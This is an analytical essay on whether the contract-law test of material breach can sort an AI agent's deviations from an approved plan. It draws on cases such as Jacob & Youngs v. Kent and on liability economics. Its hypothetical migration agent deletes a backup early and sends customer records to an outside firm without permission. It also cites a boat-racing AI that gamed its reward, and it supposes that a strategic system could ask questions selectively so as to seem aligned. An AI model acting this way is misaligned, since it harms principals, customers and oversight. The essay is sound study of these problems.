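# Where the Contract-Law Test of Material Breach Fails for AI Agents That Deviate from an Approved Plan

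## What do material breach and substantial performance decide, and how would they apply to an AI agent's plan?

In contract law, a material breach is a failure to perform serious enough to let the other party suspend its own performance and, if nobody fixes the failure in time, end it. A smaller failure is also a breach, but the contract stays in force. The other party still owes the price, less a sum for whatever is missing or wrong, and lawyers say that the party at fault has given substantial performance. Many of the best-known cases come from building work, such as a house, a flat or a heating system that somebody finished, though not quite as agreed.

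A similar problem arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as code, files, email or payments. The principal (the person or organisation for whom the agent acts) may approve a plan before the agent begins, with its steps, limits and purposes. The agent may then deviate by doing something that differs from the approved plan or leaving out something it contains, whether or not any harm results. A principal who stopped the work at every deviation would get little use out of the agent, but approving a plan would be pointless if no deviation ever led the principal to stop the work. Judges have been deciding which departures from a contract matter for more than a century, so their test is an obvious one to borrow. Whether it works for AI agents depends on its assumptions, which are hard to see without first understanding the test.

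### From breach to consequence

A court takes three questions in order: whether there was a breach, whether the breach was material, and what follows.

*Claims of Breach* (1998), a set of jury instructions from the New Jersey Courts, defines a breach as any failure to perform a contract according to its terms, whether purposeful or inadvertent. A builder who substantially performs a contract has still breached it and still owes something for the breach.

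Under the New Jersey instructions, a breach is material only if it seriously damages the purpose of the contract. Its counterpart, substantial performance, requires a good faith effort that achieved the contract's essential purpose and gave the other party the fundamental benefits it was supposed to receive, so a sincere effort that produces a useless result does not qualify.

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that the American Law Institute published in 1981, describes the consequences most fully. It is not a statute, but courts rely on it. Open Casebook's *Breach*, a chapter of an online law textbook, reprints the relevant sections with the drafters' comments and hypothetical cases. In one case, a builder finishes a $50,000 house and the owner refuses to pay the last $7,500 because of defects. If the defects are not a material breach, the builder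 can claim the $7,500 and the owner can claim damages. If they are a material breach, the builder has no claim under the contract but may recover something for the work under the law of restitution.

A material breach suspends the other side's duties but does not usually end the contract at once. The party at fault ordinarily has some time to cure the breach by putting the defective performance right. For example, if an owner misses a $5,000 progress payment, the builder may stop work. If the owner offers the money a week later, and that is not too late in all the circumstances, the builder has to go back to work and can claim only for the delay. If the owner sends neither money nor explanation for a month, it may well be too late to cure, and then the builder can leave for good and sue for the whole loss. The injured party can also choose to carry on despite a material breach. Under the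 New Jersey instructions, it then gives up that excuse for stopping but keeps its right to sue for the damage.

There is a trap in all this for the injured party. Another of the Restatement's invented cases has a subcontractor laying sewer pipe in a trench that the main contractor has allowed to fill with water. The subcontractor stops work and refuses to continue. If the contractor's failure was material, the subcontractor was within its rights. If it was not, the subcontractor's own walkout is the breach. A party that misjudges materiality therefore changes places with the wrongdoer, and the test restrains the victim of a breach about as much as it protects it. (The parties can avoid the uncertainty by stating in the contract that payment depends on a particular event, one of several stricter tests that the law has available.)

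### The wrong pipe

Most American law students first encounter substantial performance in *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, decided in January 1921 by the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. Jacob & Youngs, a building firm, had built a country house for George Kent for more than $77,000. The plumbing specification called for wrought-iron pipe of Reading manufacture. Work ended in June 1914, and Kent moved in. In March 1915 he learned that some of the pipe came from other factories. By then most of it was inside finished walls. Kent's architect ordered the firm to redo the plumbing, which would have required demolishing substantial parts of the house. The firm refused and asked for the certificate that would release the final payment. When it didn't get the certificate, it sued for the unpaid balance of $3,483.46.

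At the trial, the firm tried to show that the pipe it used matched Reading pipe in quality, appearance, market value and cost, and differed only in the name stamped on it every six or seven feet. The trial judge excluded that evidence and directed a verdict for Kent. An intermediate court reversed that decision, and the Court of Appeals found for the firm by four votes to three.

Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, began from an old distinction among three kinds of promises in a contract. Some are so independent that breaking one never excuses the other party from performing, and others are so closely connected that breaking one always does. With the third kind, a substantial departure releases the other party, while an insignificant one leads only to damages. Cardozo classified promises by considering justice and what the parties can be presumed to have meant. Withholding the price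 of a house is harsh because the owner cannot return it to the builder, as a buyer can return defective goods. Parties who intend so harsh a result for a trivial slip can be expected to write it down. If they have not, the court has to weigh the purpose of the term, the desire behind it, the excuse for departing from it and the cruelty of insisting on it.

He also set limits, which summaries of the case tend to omit. A builder has no general licence to install whatever it thinks is "just as good". No change is tolerable if it frustrates the purpose of the contract in any real or substantial measure. The rule protects only people whose fault is "both trivial and innocent", so it does not excuse a deliberate breach.

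That settled whether Kent had to pay, but not how much he could deduct. Damages are ordinarily the cost of putting the work right. Cardozo held that this measure does not apply when the cost is grossly out of proportion to the good it would do, and that the deduction is then the difference in value between what the owner got and what he should have got. For the pipe, that was nominal or nothing. He gave the example of a foundation specified in Vermont granite but built by mistake in New Hampshire granite of the same quality, where nobody would make the builder pay for taking the building down. The result depended on this second step as much as the first. If the court had excused the breach but charged the firm for new plumbing throughout the house, the firm might well have owed Kent money.

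In *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921), Kent asked the New York Court of Appeals to rehear the case because the contract also contained a promise to replace defective work. The court refused in a few lines that March. It reasoned that when a defect is trivial and innocent, the promise to replace it is itself only a side promise, and breaking it leads only to damages. Kent therefore could not make the builder replace the pipe.

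Three judges dissented and would have awarded the builder nothing. Judge McLaughlin, writing for them, noted that at most 1,000 of the 2,000 to 2,500 feet of pipe complied with the contract. The firm's superintendent had pointed out the Reading requirement to the plumbing foreman, and they had checked the first delivery together. After that, the foreman ordered pipe from his shop without naming a maker, and nobody checked what arrived. McLaughlin called this gross neglect, no better than an intentional breach. He also objected to how the majority valued the pipe. Kent's reason for wanting Reading pipe "may have been a mere whim", but he had contracted for it and had a right to it. McLaughlin quoted an older New York case, which said that if an owner orders a plain Doric column, the builder may not put up a Corinthian one, even though it is more costly and more elegant.

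The two opinions disagree about facts (how much carelessness is too much) and about whether the market's or the owner's valuation counts. Cardozo admitted that his line was "wavering and blurred", and the four-to-three vote over a single undisputed brand name supports that description.

### Why the percentage does not decide

Materiality depends on more than the cost of repairs as a share of the price, although two English cases can give the impression that this share decides it. In the first, *Hoenig v Isaacs* (1952), a contractor decorated and furnished a flat for £750. A bookcase and a wardrobe had faults that would cost £55 to fix, about 7 per cent of the price, and the customer refused to pay the £350 still outstanding. The Court of Appeal held that the contractor had substantially performed, so the customer had to pay, less an allowance for the repairs. One of the judges, Somervell,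 thought the case was close to the borderline. Another, Denning, said a customer could still withhold the whole price for a breach that goes to the root of the contract, such as abandoning the work half done.

*Bolton v Mahadeva* (1972) reached the opposite result. A central heating system installed for £560 had defects that would cost £174 to put right, about 31 per cent of the price. The trial judge awarded the installer the price less £174, but the Court of Appeal awarded him nothing. According to isurv's case summary for surveyors, the court considered both the nature of the defects and the cost of repair relative to the price. The system did not heat the house adequately, it gave off fumes that made the living rooms uncomfortable, and no slight adjustment would fix it. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, criticised the result in 1983, arguing that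 a customer who has received a benefit should pay for it unless the contract says otherwise.

The law sets no simple percentage cut-off for material breach, although these two cases alone would fit one somewhere between 7 and 31 per cent. In *Jacob & Youngs* at least half the pipe was wrong, and the builder still recovered his balance because replacing it would have been ruinously expensive in relation to the benefit. The Restatement rejects any simple rule based on the ratio of loss to price, and illustrates why with an invented case. A contractor agrees to put up and maintain ten roadside signs for a motel at $1,600 a year, but fails to build two of them, worth $500, or 31 per cent of the price. If each sign works on its own, he can recover $1,100 for the other eight. If the signs form a series that begins "10 more miles to B's place", so that a gap spoils the rest, he can recover nothing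 under the contract. (The example concerns a neighbouring rule, on when a contract splits into parts that each carry their own price, but the Restatement compares that rule's standard to the one for materiality.) Materiality depends on how the missing part affects the use of the whole, which a percentage does not show.

### Five circumstances

In place of a ratio, section 241 of the Restatement lists five circumstances that bear on whether a failure is material. The New Jersey instructions copy the list word for word, or very nearly. In plain words:

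- (a) How much of the benefit that it reasonably expected does the injured party lose? In a building contract, defects in structural soundness ordinarily weigh heavily.
- (b) Can money make up for the loss? A loss whose amount the injured party could not prove with reasonable certainty is one that money compensates badly.
- (c) How much would the party at fault forfeit? Forfeiture is the loss that falls on someone who has done most of the work and then goes unpaid. It is worst when the failure comes late and the work cannot be taken back and sold to somebody else.
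- (d) How likely is a cure? Reasonable assurances, or security that the injured party already holds, argue against materiality. Other defaults argue for it, as does financial weakness that suggests an inability to put things right.
- (e) Did the party at fault keep to standards of good faith and fair dealing?

The drafters describe these as "circumstances, not rules". The list has no weights or order of priority, and no set number of items has to be satisfied. Two more of the invented cases show that fault alone does not decide whether a breach is material. In one, a builder finishes a $250,000 supermarket but, out of spite over an unrelated quarrel, refuses to build a compressor cover that another builder would supply for $300. The breach is deliberate but not material, because the owner loses little, money covers the loss and the builder would otherwise forfeit a $40,000 balance. In the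 other, a seller of 300 crates of onions can ship only 240 because the government has requisitioned space on the only available ship. The seller has done nothing wrong, but the failure is material because the buyer does not get what he bargained for and the seller still has onions to sell. The Restatement is more lenient here than Cardozo, who treated a wilful breach as decisive.

The drafters also turned the Reading pipe case into an example, with rounder numbers, and reached the same result as Cardozo. They based it on three of the five circumstances: the owner's small loss (a), the builder's large forfeiture (c) and the innocence of the mistake (e).

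### Applying the test to an agent's plan

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how legal concepts might help in designing AI systems and sorts it into three lines. The first designs AI systems to comply with the content of legal rules. The second adapts methods of legal interpretation to guide a system when its instructions don't cover a situation. The third uses legal concepts as a "structural blueprint" for problems of reliability, trust and cooperation. The survey starts from the premise that law and AI alignment face some of the same difficulties, such as delegating authority to someone whose conduct the delegator cannot fully specify in advance. It treats law as a lower bound that complements other methods, and its analysis does not require regarding an AI system as a legal person.

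Using material breach to sort an agent's deviations extends the structural blueprint. It borrows the doctrine's structure without assuming that the agent has signed anything or could appear in court.

Suppose a company approves an AI agent's plan to migrate its customer database to a new server. The plan names the software library (a package of ready-made code) that will convert the records. The agent is to copy the records, check that the new copy is complete, and only then delete the old backup. The plan gives no outside firm access to the data. The agent deviates from the plan in three ways. It swaps the named library for an equivalent one. It deletes the old backup before the check, when the company has no other tested copy. And when errors in the records hold up the conversion, it sends the customer records to an outside firm that corrects addresses and removes duplicates.

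The consequences of breach in contract law translate fairly easily to an AI agent. Damages alone would correspond to accepting the migration and correcting the difference afterwards. Suspension becomes pausing the agent and withdrawing its access, cure becomes restoring what the plan called for, and termination becomes ending the assignment. But materiality has a different purpose here. In contract law it determines when a party may stop, and a contractor who walks off over something trivial commits a breach. A company can switch off its own agent without wronging the agent, so it would use the test to decide when stopping is worth the trouble. The agent's designers would use it to set when the agent should halt and ask.

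The table applies the five circumstances to the three deviations and marks the places where a circumstance has no clear counterpart.

| Circumstance | Equivalent library | Backup deleted before the check | Records sent to the cleaning service |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Benefit lost | Little or none, if the converted records come out the same | None if the copy is complete; possibly the whole database if it is not | Control over who holds the data, even if the records come back cleaner |
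| (b) Money as a remedy | Easy to price: some hours of an engineer's time. No clear counterpart for the payer, since the agent owns nothing | Hard to price if nobody can rebuild the records. Same gap about the payer | Hard to price, and much of the harm falls on customers, who had no part in the plan. Same gap about the payer |
| (c) Forfeiture | No clear counterpart: the agent has no price to lose | No clear counterpart | No clear counterpart |
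| (d) Likelihood of cure | High: put the named library back and run the conversion again | Low: a fresh backup of an unchecked copy would repeat its errors | Partial: the service can erase its copy, but nobody can undo the disclosure |
| (e) Good faith | No clear counterpart in a state of mind; the nearest evidence is whether the agent reported the swap | No clear counterpart; the nearest evidence is whether the agent reported the deletion promptly | No clear counterpart; the nearest evidence is whether the agent reported the transfer, and to whom |

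Replacing the library is like replacing the Reading pipe. If the new library does the same work, the company loses nothing it would notice, and rebuilding the migration just to use the library named in the plan would be a waste. But McLaughlin's objection also applies, and it is stronger in software than in plumbing. A company may name a library because its security staff have reviewed it, or because its lawyers won't accept the other library's licence, and the plan need not state either reason. The pipes were equivalent to everyone except perhaps Kent, and an agent that compares the two libraries by their output will likewise find them equivalent.

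Less of the test also applies to the agent than the table's five rows suggest. The drafters excused the builder in the Reading pipe case on circumstances (a), (c) and (e). The agent has no counterpart to (c), the builder's hardship that did so much to persuade Cardozo, and only a rough substitute for (e). The verdict on the library therefore depends almost entirely on (a), the principal's own loss. Somebody else may stand to lose a fee, such as the firm that sells the agent's services, but that is a different party with different interests, and it may not have known of the plan.

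In the backup example, the result of the test depends on whether the new copy turns out to be complete. If it is complete, the company has lost nothing, the difference in value is zero, and the early deletion is trivial by the reasoning that decided the pipe case. If a tenth of the records are missing, the same act, done at the same moment with the same information, is a disaster. One can try to avoid this by describing the benefit the company expected as protection against a bad copy until the copy was checked. The company lost that protection whether or not the copy was bad, just as someone whose fire insurance has lapsed is worse off even in a year without fires. That seems to be the better reading of "the benefit which he reasonably expected", and it makes the deletion material in both cases. But it requires whoever applies the test to value a risk, whereas the building cases mostly involved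 a visible defect and a repair bill.

The transfer to the cleaning service is material on nearly any reading of the list. The company wanted its records moved but also kept in-house. The second expectation has failed, money is a poor substitute, and the cure is incomplete. Measuring the deviation as a percentage would be badly misleading, because the service's fee may be a tiny fraction of the migration's cost and the database may well be in better order than the plan promised.

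The test sorts the three deviations roughly as a sensible manager would, which counts in its favour, though the backup remains a real difficulty. But it relies on four assumptions that fit an AI agent poorly. The first is that judgment can wait until after the event. Cardozo ruled on the pipe six and a half years after the builders had left, with the house standing and the facts in evidence, whereas a ruling on the customer records would come when the records had already gone. The second is that money can make good the harm or later work can undo it, which is true of the pipe but not of a disclosure. The third is that the counterparty can be held to account. Kent could refuse to pay the firm, and the firm could answer for its subcontractor's mistake, but the agent has no assets and is owed no money that could be withheld. The fourth is that the parties share norms. Everyone in the courtroom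 knew roughly what a house is for and what a builder may fairly treat as a detail, even if they split four to three on the pipe, but nothing in the approved plan ensures that an AI agent will draw the line between details and essentials where its principal would.

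## Why does contract law tolerate small deviations?

Contract law generally doesn't let an owner refuse to pay for a house just because the builder used the wrong brand of pipe, even though a stricter rule might make builders more careful. There are two economic arguments for this tolerance. First, no agreement can cover every situation, so its words are an imperfect record of what the parties wanted, and enforcing every word would often produce results that neither side would have chosen. Second, compensating for the few deviations that do harm often costs less than stopping to check every deviation beforehand. Both arguments extend to an AI agent with an approved plan, but they rest on conditions that the agent may not meet.

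### Why contracts have gaps

Parties always write an incomplete contract, one without terms for some of the situations that may arise. If they could write a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes what each of them must do and will receive in every possible situation, they would not need a test of materiality. They could look up the clause that covers, for example, the wrong pipe found behind finished walls.

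*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons economists and legal scholars have given for why contracts are incomplete. People fail to think of everything. Thinking through and drafting more clauses costs money, and eventually another clause isn't worth the expense. Some terms would be expensive to enforce because they call for elaborate evidence or invite disputes. Other matters are not verifiable, which means that nobody could prove them to a court at reasonable cost, even if both parties could see them. A contract can also look complete when it isn't. If a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, the contract makes no exception for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for peas that arrive rotten, but neither party meant the farmer to deliver after the hurricane or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

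Some gaps in contracts are deliberate. The parties may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, or they may prefer to leave a question to a judge who will have the facts. One party may also keep quiet about a possible problem because raising it would reveal something that gets them a worse deal.

The doctrine of material breach fills a gap in the contract. Kent's contract named the pipe but did not say whether the builder would forfeit the whole unpaid balance if the wrong pipe went in by mistake. Economic reasoning supports Cardozo's guess about what the parties meant. A builder who could lose the balance over any slip would have to inspect every length of pipe or charge more to cover the risk. Most owners would presumably prefer a cheaper house and a right to damages. A court that supplies the term most people want saves them the work of drafting it.

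In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, developers write a reward function that scores what the system does in each situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such mistakes in reward functions are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. The first two columns of the table give their parallels, and the third extends them to the plan for the database migration.

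| Why contracts are incomplete | Why reward functions go wrong | Why an approved plan has gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The parties did not foresee a situation | The designer did not foresee a side effect | Nobody expected errors in the records to hold up the conversion |
| Another clause costs more than it is worth | More engineering costs more than it is worth | A principal who must specify every file operation might as well do the job |
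| Nobody could prove the matter to a court | Nobody knows how to make a system learn the reward | The company may have no way to prove that every converted record is right |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward | The principal expects to answer questions as they come up |
| The parties leave the gap to a judge | The designer leaves the gap to a third party | No judge is on hand while the agent works |
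| A party holds back information | The designer deliberately keeps information from the system during training | The company keeps its security reasons for choosing a library to itself |

The parallel is weakest in the last row. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that designers and machines do not bargain over rewards as people bargain over contracts. A more basic difference is that an employee starts with interests of her own, whereas a designer chooses what an AI system will pursue. The two reply that this difference shrinks once the reward departs from what people want. The system may then earn a high reward while serving its principal badly, as an employee on a badly designed bonus scheme might.

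An agent works under a reward function as well as an approved plan. A developer sets the reward during training, long before the principal writes a plan in ordinary language for a single job. When the plan doesn't cover a situation, what the agent does depends partly on what its training rewarded. Economists have studied a similar problem in pay. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can be the better contract. An agent whose training rewarded finished migrations could likewise be expected to fill gaps in the plan in whatever way gets the migration finished, such as sending the records to an outside firm.

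### The worker and the vase

People manage with incomplete contracts because much of the agreement lies outside the document. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this with an example adapted from a 2016 paper on AI accidents by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later, somebody puts a vase of water in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over.

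Now suppose a human worker has the same contract. It pays her for each box and contains nothing about vases, since there were none when she took the job. She walks round the vase anyway. Her contract includes an implied term, an unstated obligation that law or custom adds to an agreement. If she breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it or dismiss her. Other employers may hear about it, people will criticise her, and she may feel guilty or incompetent.

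When they make the agreement, the employer knows that he will forget to mention some things and that the worker will figure out most of them. She knows that the job will include reasonable unstated obligations, such as not breaking things, but not unreasonable ones, such as finishing the work after he has locked her out. This makes both of them more willing to sign a short contract.

A general instruction to disturb as little as possible would not solve the robot's problem, because moving boxes is itself a disturbance and sometimes the robot should break the vase. The boxes may contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it would anger the gods and harm their recovery. The right action changes with these facts, even though the boxes, the room and the vase stay the same.

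For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose AI systems that can predict which actions a community would punish, whatever its norms, and that count a predicted punishment against an action. They consider giving AI systems a list of human norms as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They also distinguish predicting punishment from learning an individual's preferences, because norms are patterns in a group's behaviour.

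Because of that distinction, predicting how the community would react to a deviation from an approved plan would miss the kind of whim that Judge McLaughlin thought Kent was entitled to. An agent might reasonably conclude that people wouldn't condemn it for using an equivalent library, and never discover that this company had a reason for its choice. The method could still work if the community also disapproves of overriding someone's express choice without asking. But the useful norm would then be about asking, and it would not help the agent tell large deviations from small ones.

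Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield caution that the external penalties a worker faces, such as damages or the loss of future work, "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context". They look instead to penalties that people impose on themselves. Very young children will object when someone breaks the arbitrary rules of a game they have just learned, and between the ages of two and three, children come to understand that a rule may hold in one setting and not another. The counterpart in an AI system would be a built-in loss whenever the system predicts that people would judge an action wrongful.

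An internal penalty of this kind is a plausible substitute, but it removes a safeguard. People who feel no guilt about breaking a vase still face the bill and dismissal. If training fails to produce the internal penalty in an agent, there may be no other deterrent. The proposal was also a research programme, with no experiment to show that it would work, and evidence on whether today's agents follow human norms has accumulated only since then. For contract law, the example suggests that courts can forgive small departures partly because many other pressures keep departures small.

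*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade et al., 2025) applies the same framework to large language models, the text-trained systems on which chatbots and most current AI agents run. It defines a contract as a pair of an action by the model and a reward function that scores the model's output for a given prompt. The user sees the output but not how the model arrived at it. Because the reward cannot cover every prompt and answer, the model may satisfy the contract's terms without serving their purpose. For example, a model trained to be helpful may learn to give long answers because they score well. Even a term as simple as "no harmful bias" leaves open what counts as harmful, and recommending an evening in a bar may be fine in one country and unacceptable in another.

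This arrangement is a contract only in a loose sense. In Stanczak and colleagues' account, a model implicitly accepts the contract when it goes along with the desired behaviour and rejects it when training fails to produce that behaviour, which is far from consent. They also warn against taking the metaphor too literally. They find it useful for diagnosing why nobody can specify a model's objectives in full, but less useful as a guide to solutions, because it implies that a principal and an agent need only finish writing their agreement. That leaves out the question of who gets to write the terms, and everyone else with a stake in them, such as the customers in the migration example.

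### Paying afterwards or checking first

The incompleteness of contracts explains why courts do not hold people to every word, but not why it is safe to let departures happen and deal with the consequences later. The most useful work on that second question comes from the economics of accidents, which compares liability, under which people pay for the harm they have caused, with regulation, under which an authority sets a standard that they must meet whether or not anyone is harmed. Letting an agent deviate and dealing with the consequences later resembles liability, while requiring approval before certain actions resembles regulation.

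Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the comparison in a working paper that the *Journal of Legal Studies* published the following year. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four determinants of which method works better:

- whether the authority or the private parties know more about the risk;
- whether the parties could pay in full for the harm;
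- whether they might escape a lawsuit;
- how much each method costs to administer.

He concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, that serious hazards to health or the environment call for substantial regulation, and that the law broadly follows this pattern.

A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the first three determinants into a formula. Someone can spend an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimises

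x + p(x)h,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. If victims sue only with probability q, and the injurer's assets are y, then under liability the injurer minimises

x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

instead. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, since nobody can pay more than they have. To take an invented case, an injurer who could do $10,000 of harm, owns $2,000 and faces an even chance of a lawsuit will take only as much care as if the harm were $1,000.

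Regulation avoids that weakness because everyone must meet the standard, rich or poor. But a regulator who knows only the average harm has to set one standard for all, which requires too much care from people whose activities are fairly safe and too little from people whose activities are dangerous. In the model, regulation therefore does better when q or y is low, or when the parties are so alike that one standard suits them. Otherwise the best policy uses both, and the required standard can be lower than under regulation alone because liability leads the more dangerous parties to exceed it. When q or y is very low, however, liability adds nothing to the standard.

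Administrative costs are a reason to judge conduct after harm occurs rather than before. Shavell (2012) points out that courts examine whether someone was negligent only if harm occurs, whereas regulators ordinarily check compliance regardless, so courts conduct fewer inquiries and can make each one more thorough. Each inquiry is still expensive. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the legal system spends at least a dollar on administration for every dollar that victims receive.

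The four determinants correspond only loosely to the four assumptions behind the materiality test. The closest match is the assumption that the counterparty is answerable for its failures, which covers two of the determinants, the ability to pay and the chance of escaping suit. The agent itself cannot pay anything (y is zero), so any payment has to come from a person or firm behind it.

The assumption that money or later work can repair the harm is separate from the assumption that the injurer can pay. In Shavell's model, harm is a sum of money that the injurer may not have. But even a defendant wealthy enough to pay any sum for disclosing the customer records could not make them private again. Liability might still deter future disclosures if the payment is large enough, but that is little help to a principal deciding whether to allow this one.

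Liability by definition involves judging conduct after the event, and the main argument for waiting until then is that it saves administrative costs. Shavell's comparison shows why it does, but is much less useful for judging whether waiting leaves enough time to prevent harm already under way. In the model, the prospect of having to pay influences injurers before the accident, when they choose how much care to take. The argument therefore holds for an AI agent only if the prospect of a later judgment influences its choices beforehand in the same way.

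Of Shavell's determinants, knowledge of the risk is the closest to shared norms, but the match is poor. In the middle of a job, an agent often knows more than its principal about the state of the files, which on Shavell's reasoning favours letting it decide. But the principal may know things that the agent doesn't, such as why the company chose a particular library. Shavell allows for this by extending the model to include a part of the harm that only the regulator knows. If the parties underestimate that part, liability leads them to take even less care, and a standard can correct the error. The disagreement in this extension is still about the amount of harm. An agent could estimate precisely how likely the cleaning service is to leak the records and still fail to see that the company considers sending them out a loss even if nothing leaks.

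### When tolerance pays

A simple formula shows how these considerations combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no court applies it.

Suppose that a deviation causes a loss L with probability p. If the loss occurs, the principal detects it and proves what caused it with probability d, and then recovers a share r of it through repair or payment. The expected loss is pL, and the expected recovery is pL multiplied by d and r. What remains uncovered is pL(1 − dr). The alternative is for the agent to stop and ask, which costs c in delay and in the principal's attention, and which prevents the loss. The principal should therefore tolerate the deviation when

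pL(1 − dr) < c.

Suppose a deviation carries a 1 per cent chance of losing $10,000, and asking first costs $20. The expected loss is $100. If dr is 0.9, the uncovered part of that loss is $10, so tolerating the deviation is cheaper than asking. If dr is 0.1, the uncovered part is $90, and the agent should ask. The break-even point is at dr = 0.8, where the uncovered part is $20. Whether the agent should ask about the same deviation therefore depends on the prospects of putting things right.

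The formula is closely related to Shavell's. Here d is the probability of suit, and r is the fraction of the harm that the injurer's assets can cover. The uncovered loss is the expected harm minus the injurer's expected payment. The injurer can ignore this loss because the victim bears it.

Because d and r are multiplied, both have to be high. Even if the principal detects 90 per cent of losses and recovers 80 per cent of each, dr is only 0.72, the uncovered loss is $28, and the agent should still ask. A perfect record of the agent's actions doesn't reduce the uncovered loss if the principal can recover nothing. The principal can also accept more risk when dr is higher. With the same L and c, the principal should tolerate deviations with up to a 2 per cent chance of loss when dr is 0.9, but only up to about 0.2 per cent when dr is 0.1.

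The three deviations in the migration give different results. If the replacement library has a one in ten chance of failing and would cost $150 to reverse, the expected loss is $15, so tolerating the change is worthwhile even without any recovery. This assumes the company had no special reason for choosing the original library. After the backup is deleted, someone would probably notice any missing records, so d is high, but r is low because no other tested copy exists. In the transfer to the cleaning service, r is close to zero for the disclosure itself, so the agent should ask unless the expected loss is smaller than the cost of asking.

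The burden of asking first also helps to explain why Cardozo protected only innocent mistakes. The builder in the pipe case did not know that the wrong pipe was going in, so he had no question to put to the architect and would have had to check every delivery to prevent the error. Someone who knowingly departs from a contract can ask first, which is much less of a burden than checking everything. An agent that replaces a library usually does so knowingly, so the economic argument for tolerating its deviation is weaker than the argument for tolerating the builder's. Asking can still cause delay and expense. A question at two in the morning may hold up the work until nine, and a principal who receives fifty questions a day at $20 each spends $1,000 a day on them.

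The formula does not account for ruinous losses. A one in a million chance of losing $100 million also has an expected loss of $100, so the formula treats it like the earlier example. But a company worth $5 million could not absorb a $100 million loss, and a recovery rate of 90 per cent would be unrealistic because almost nobody could pay $90 million. Simple versions of Shavell's model have the same limitation because they assume that people care only about average losses. Shavell notes that when people dislike risk, protecting them from it becomes a goal in itself, and insurance can help meet it. Where no insurer would cover the loss, a principal needs a separate limit on the worst outcome, however unlikely it is.

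The formula also assumes that asking always prevents the loss, although principals can approve bad ideas. If their review catches only a share v of the losses, asking saves v · pL(1 − dr). With dr at 0.1, a review that catches half of the losses saves $45, which still exceeds the $20 cost of asking. A review that catches a fifth saves only $18, so asking is no longer worthwhile. Applying the formula literally would then mean tolerating the deviation because the reviewer is poor, which is perverse when the danger hasn't changed. It might be better to deny the agent the access that makes the deviation possible. Judgments made after a deviation can also be wrong. Shavell describes how court errors can lead people to take excessive care to avoid being mistakenly found negligent. Similarly, if developers penalised agents for harmless deviations, the agents might start asking about everything.

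Finally, the formula holds p fixed, but people adjust their behaviour to what they expect to pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, argue that escaping suit and being unable to pay affect injurers' behaviour differently. Shavell's formula suggests why. A lower chance of suit weakens the incentive to take care at every level of harm, while limited assets weaken it only when the harm exceeds them, after which the injurer has no reason to avoid causing more. The product dr does not distinguish between these effects. The distinction does not matter for adding up the principal's losses, but it would matter for predicting what the firm behind an agent will do to prevent them.

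A principal also cannot assume that an agent asks about the right things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether an AI system's willingness to seek human input could be a sign that its aims match its principal's, since interruptions are worse for a system whose aims differ. They caution that the number of questions would probably be a poor sign. A sufficiently strategic system could ask often about matters on which it and the principal already agree, and act without asking on the rest.

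## Can a judgment made after the event govern an agent while it acts?

A principal who can't rely on an agent to ask about the right things has to judge its conduct in some other way. In contract law, a court generally decides whether a breach was material after the work has stopped, when it has documents, witnesses and usually the result to consider, and the decision may take months. This is a reasonable way to settle who owes what, but it can guide an agent that is still working only if someone learns of the deviation in time and can predict the court's judgment.

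*L.L. Lewis Construction v. Adrian*, a 2004 Missouri case, shows how much a court gains from knowing the outcome. The termination chapter of the treatise *Bruner & O'Connor on Construction Law*, available from the law firm Faegre Drinker, ranks the case among the best recent applications of the five circumstances in section 241. A contractor had built an addition to a family's house, and the appeal court found against him on all five. By then, the court knew that the weight of the addition had damaged the house, that the sagging floors would have to be removed, and that the owners had repeatedly left messages asking him to finish the work. The fourth circumstance is the likelihood of a cure. The court already knew that the contractor had not cured the breach, but the owners had to predict whether he would when they refused to let him back on the site.

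### Stopping before a court has ruled

The owners' decision shows that contract law also guides parties while they act. The Faegre Drinker chapter explains that ending a contract for material breach is a self-help remedy, which a party uses without asking a judge first, and that each side has to assess the other's breaches while the work is going on. Courts then hold the party that used the remedy strictly to account.

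Section 251 of the Restatement also provides a milder option that a party can use before any harm occurs. A party with reasonable grounds to expect a very serious breach may demand adequate assurance that the other side will perform. While waiting, it may suspend its own performance if that is reasonable, except for anything the other side has already paid for. If no adequate assurance arrives within a reasonable time, it may treat that as a refusal to perform.

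A party that ends a contract too readily may pay heavily. In *CJP Contractors v. United States* (1999), a government official ended a $632,000 contract because she believed the contractor was falling behind. She had not looked at a schedule or at how many workers the job needed. The court found that the contractor could have substantially finished in the 47 extra days it was entitled to. The government had to pay the contractor $585,000 for its work up to the termination and could not recover the $701,000 it had paid another firm to complete the job, which brought the total to more than twice the original price.

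Courts know that hindsight can be unfair to whoever had to make such a decision. In *McDonnell Douglas v. United States* (2003), a federal appeals court held that a judge reviewing a termination for slow progress should consider the events that led up to it, not what came out later, because any other standard would require perfect foresight. Extending that principle from the party that stops the work to the party that deviates would support judging the early deletion of the backup by its risk rather than its result. According to the chapter, however, judges and jurors may use hindsight even when instructed not to.

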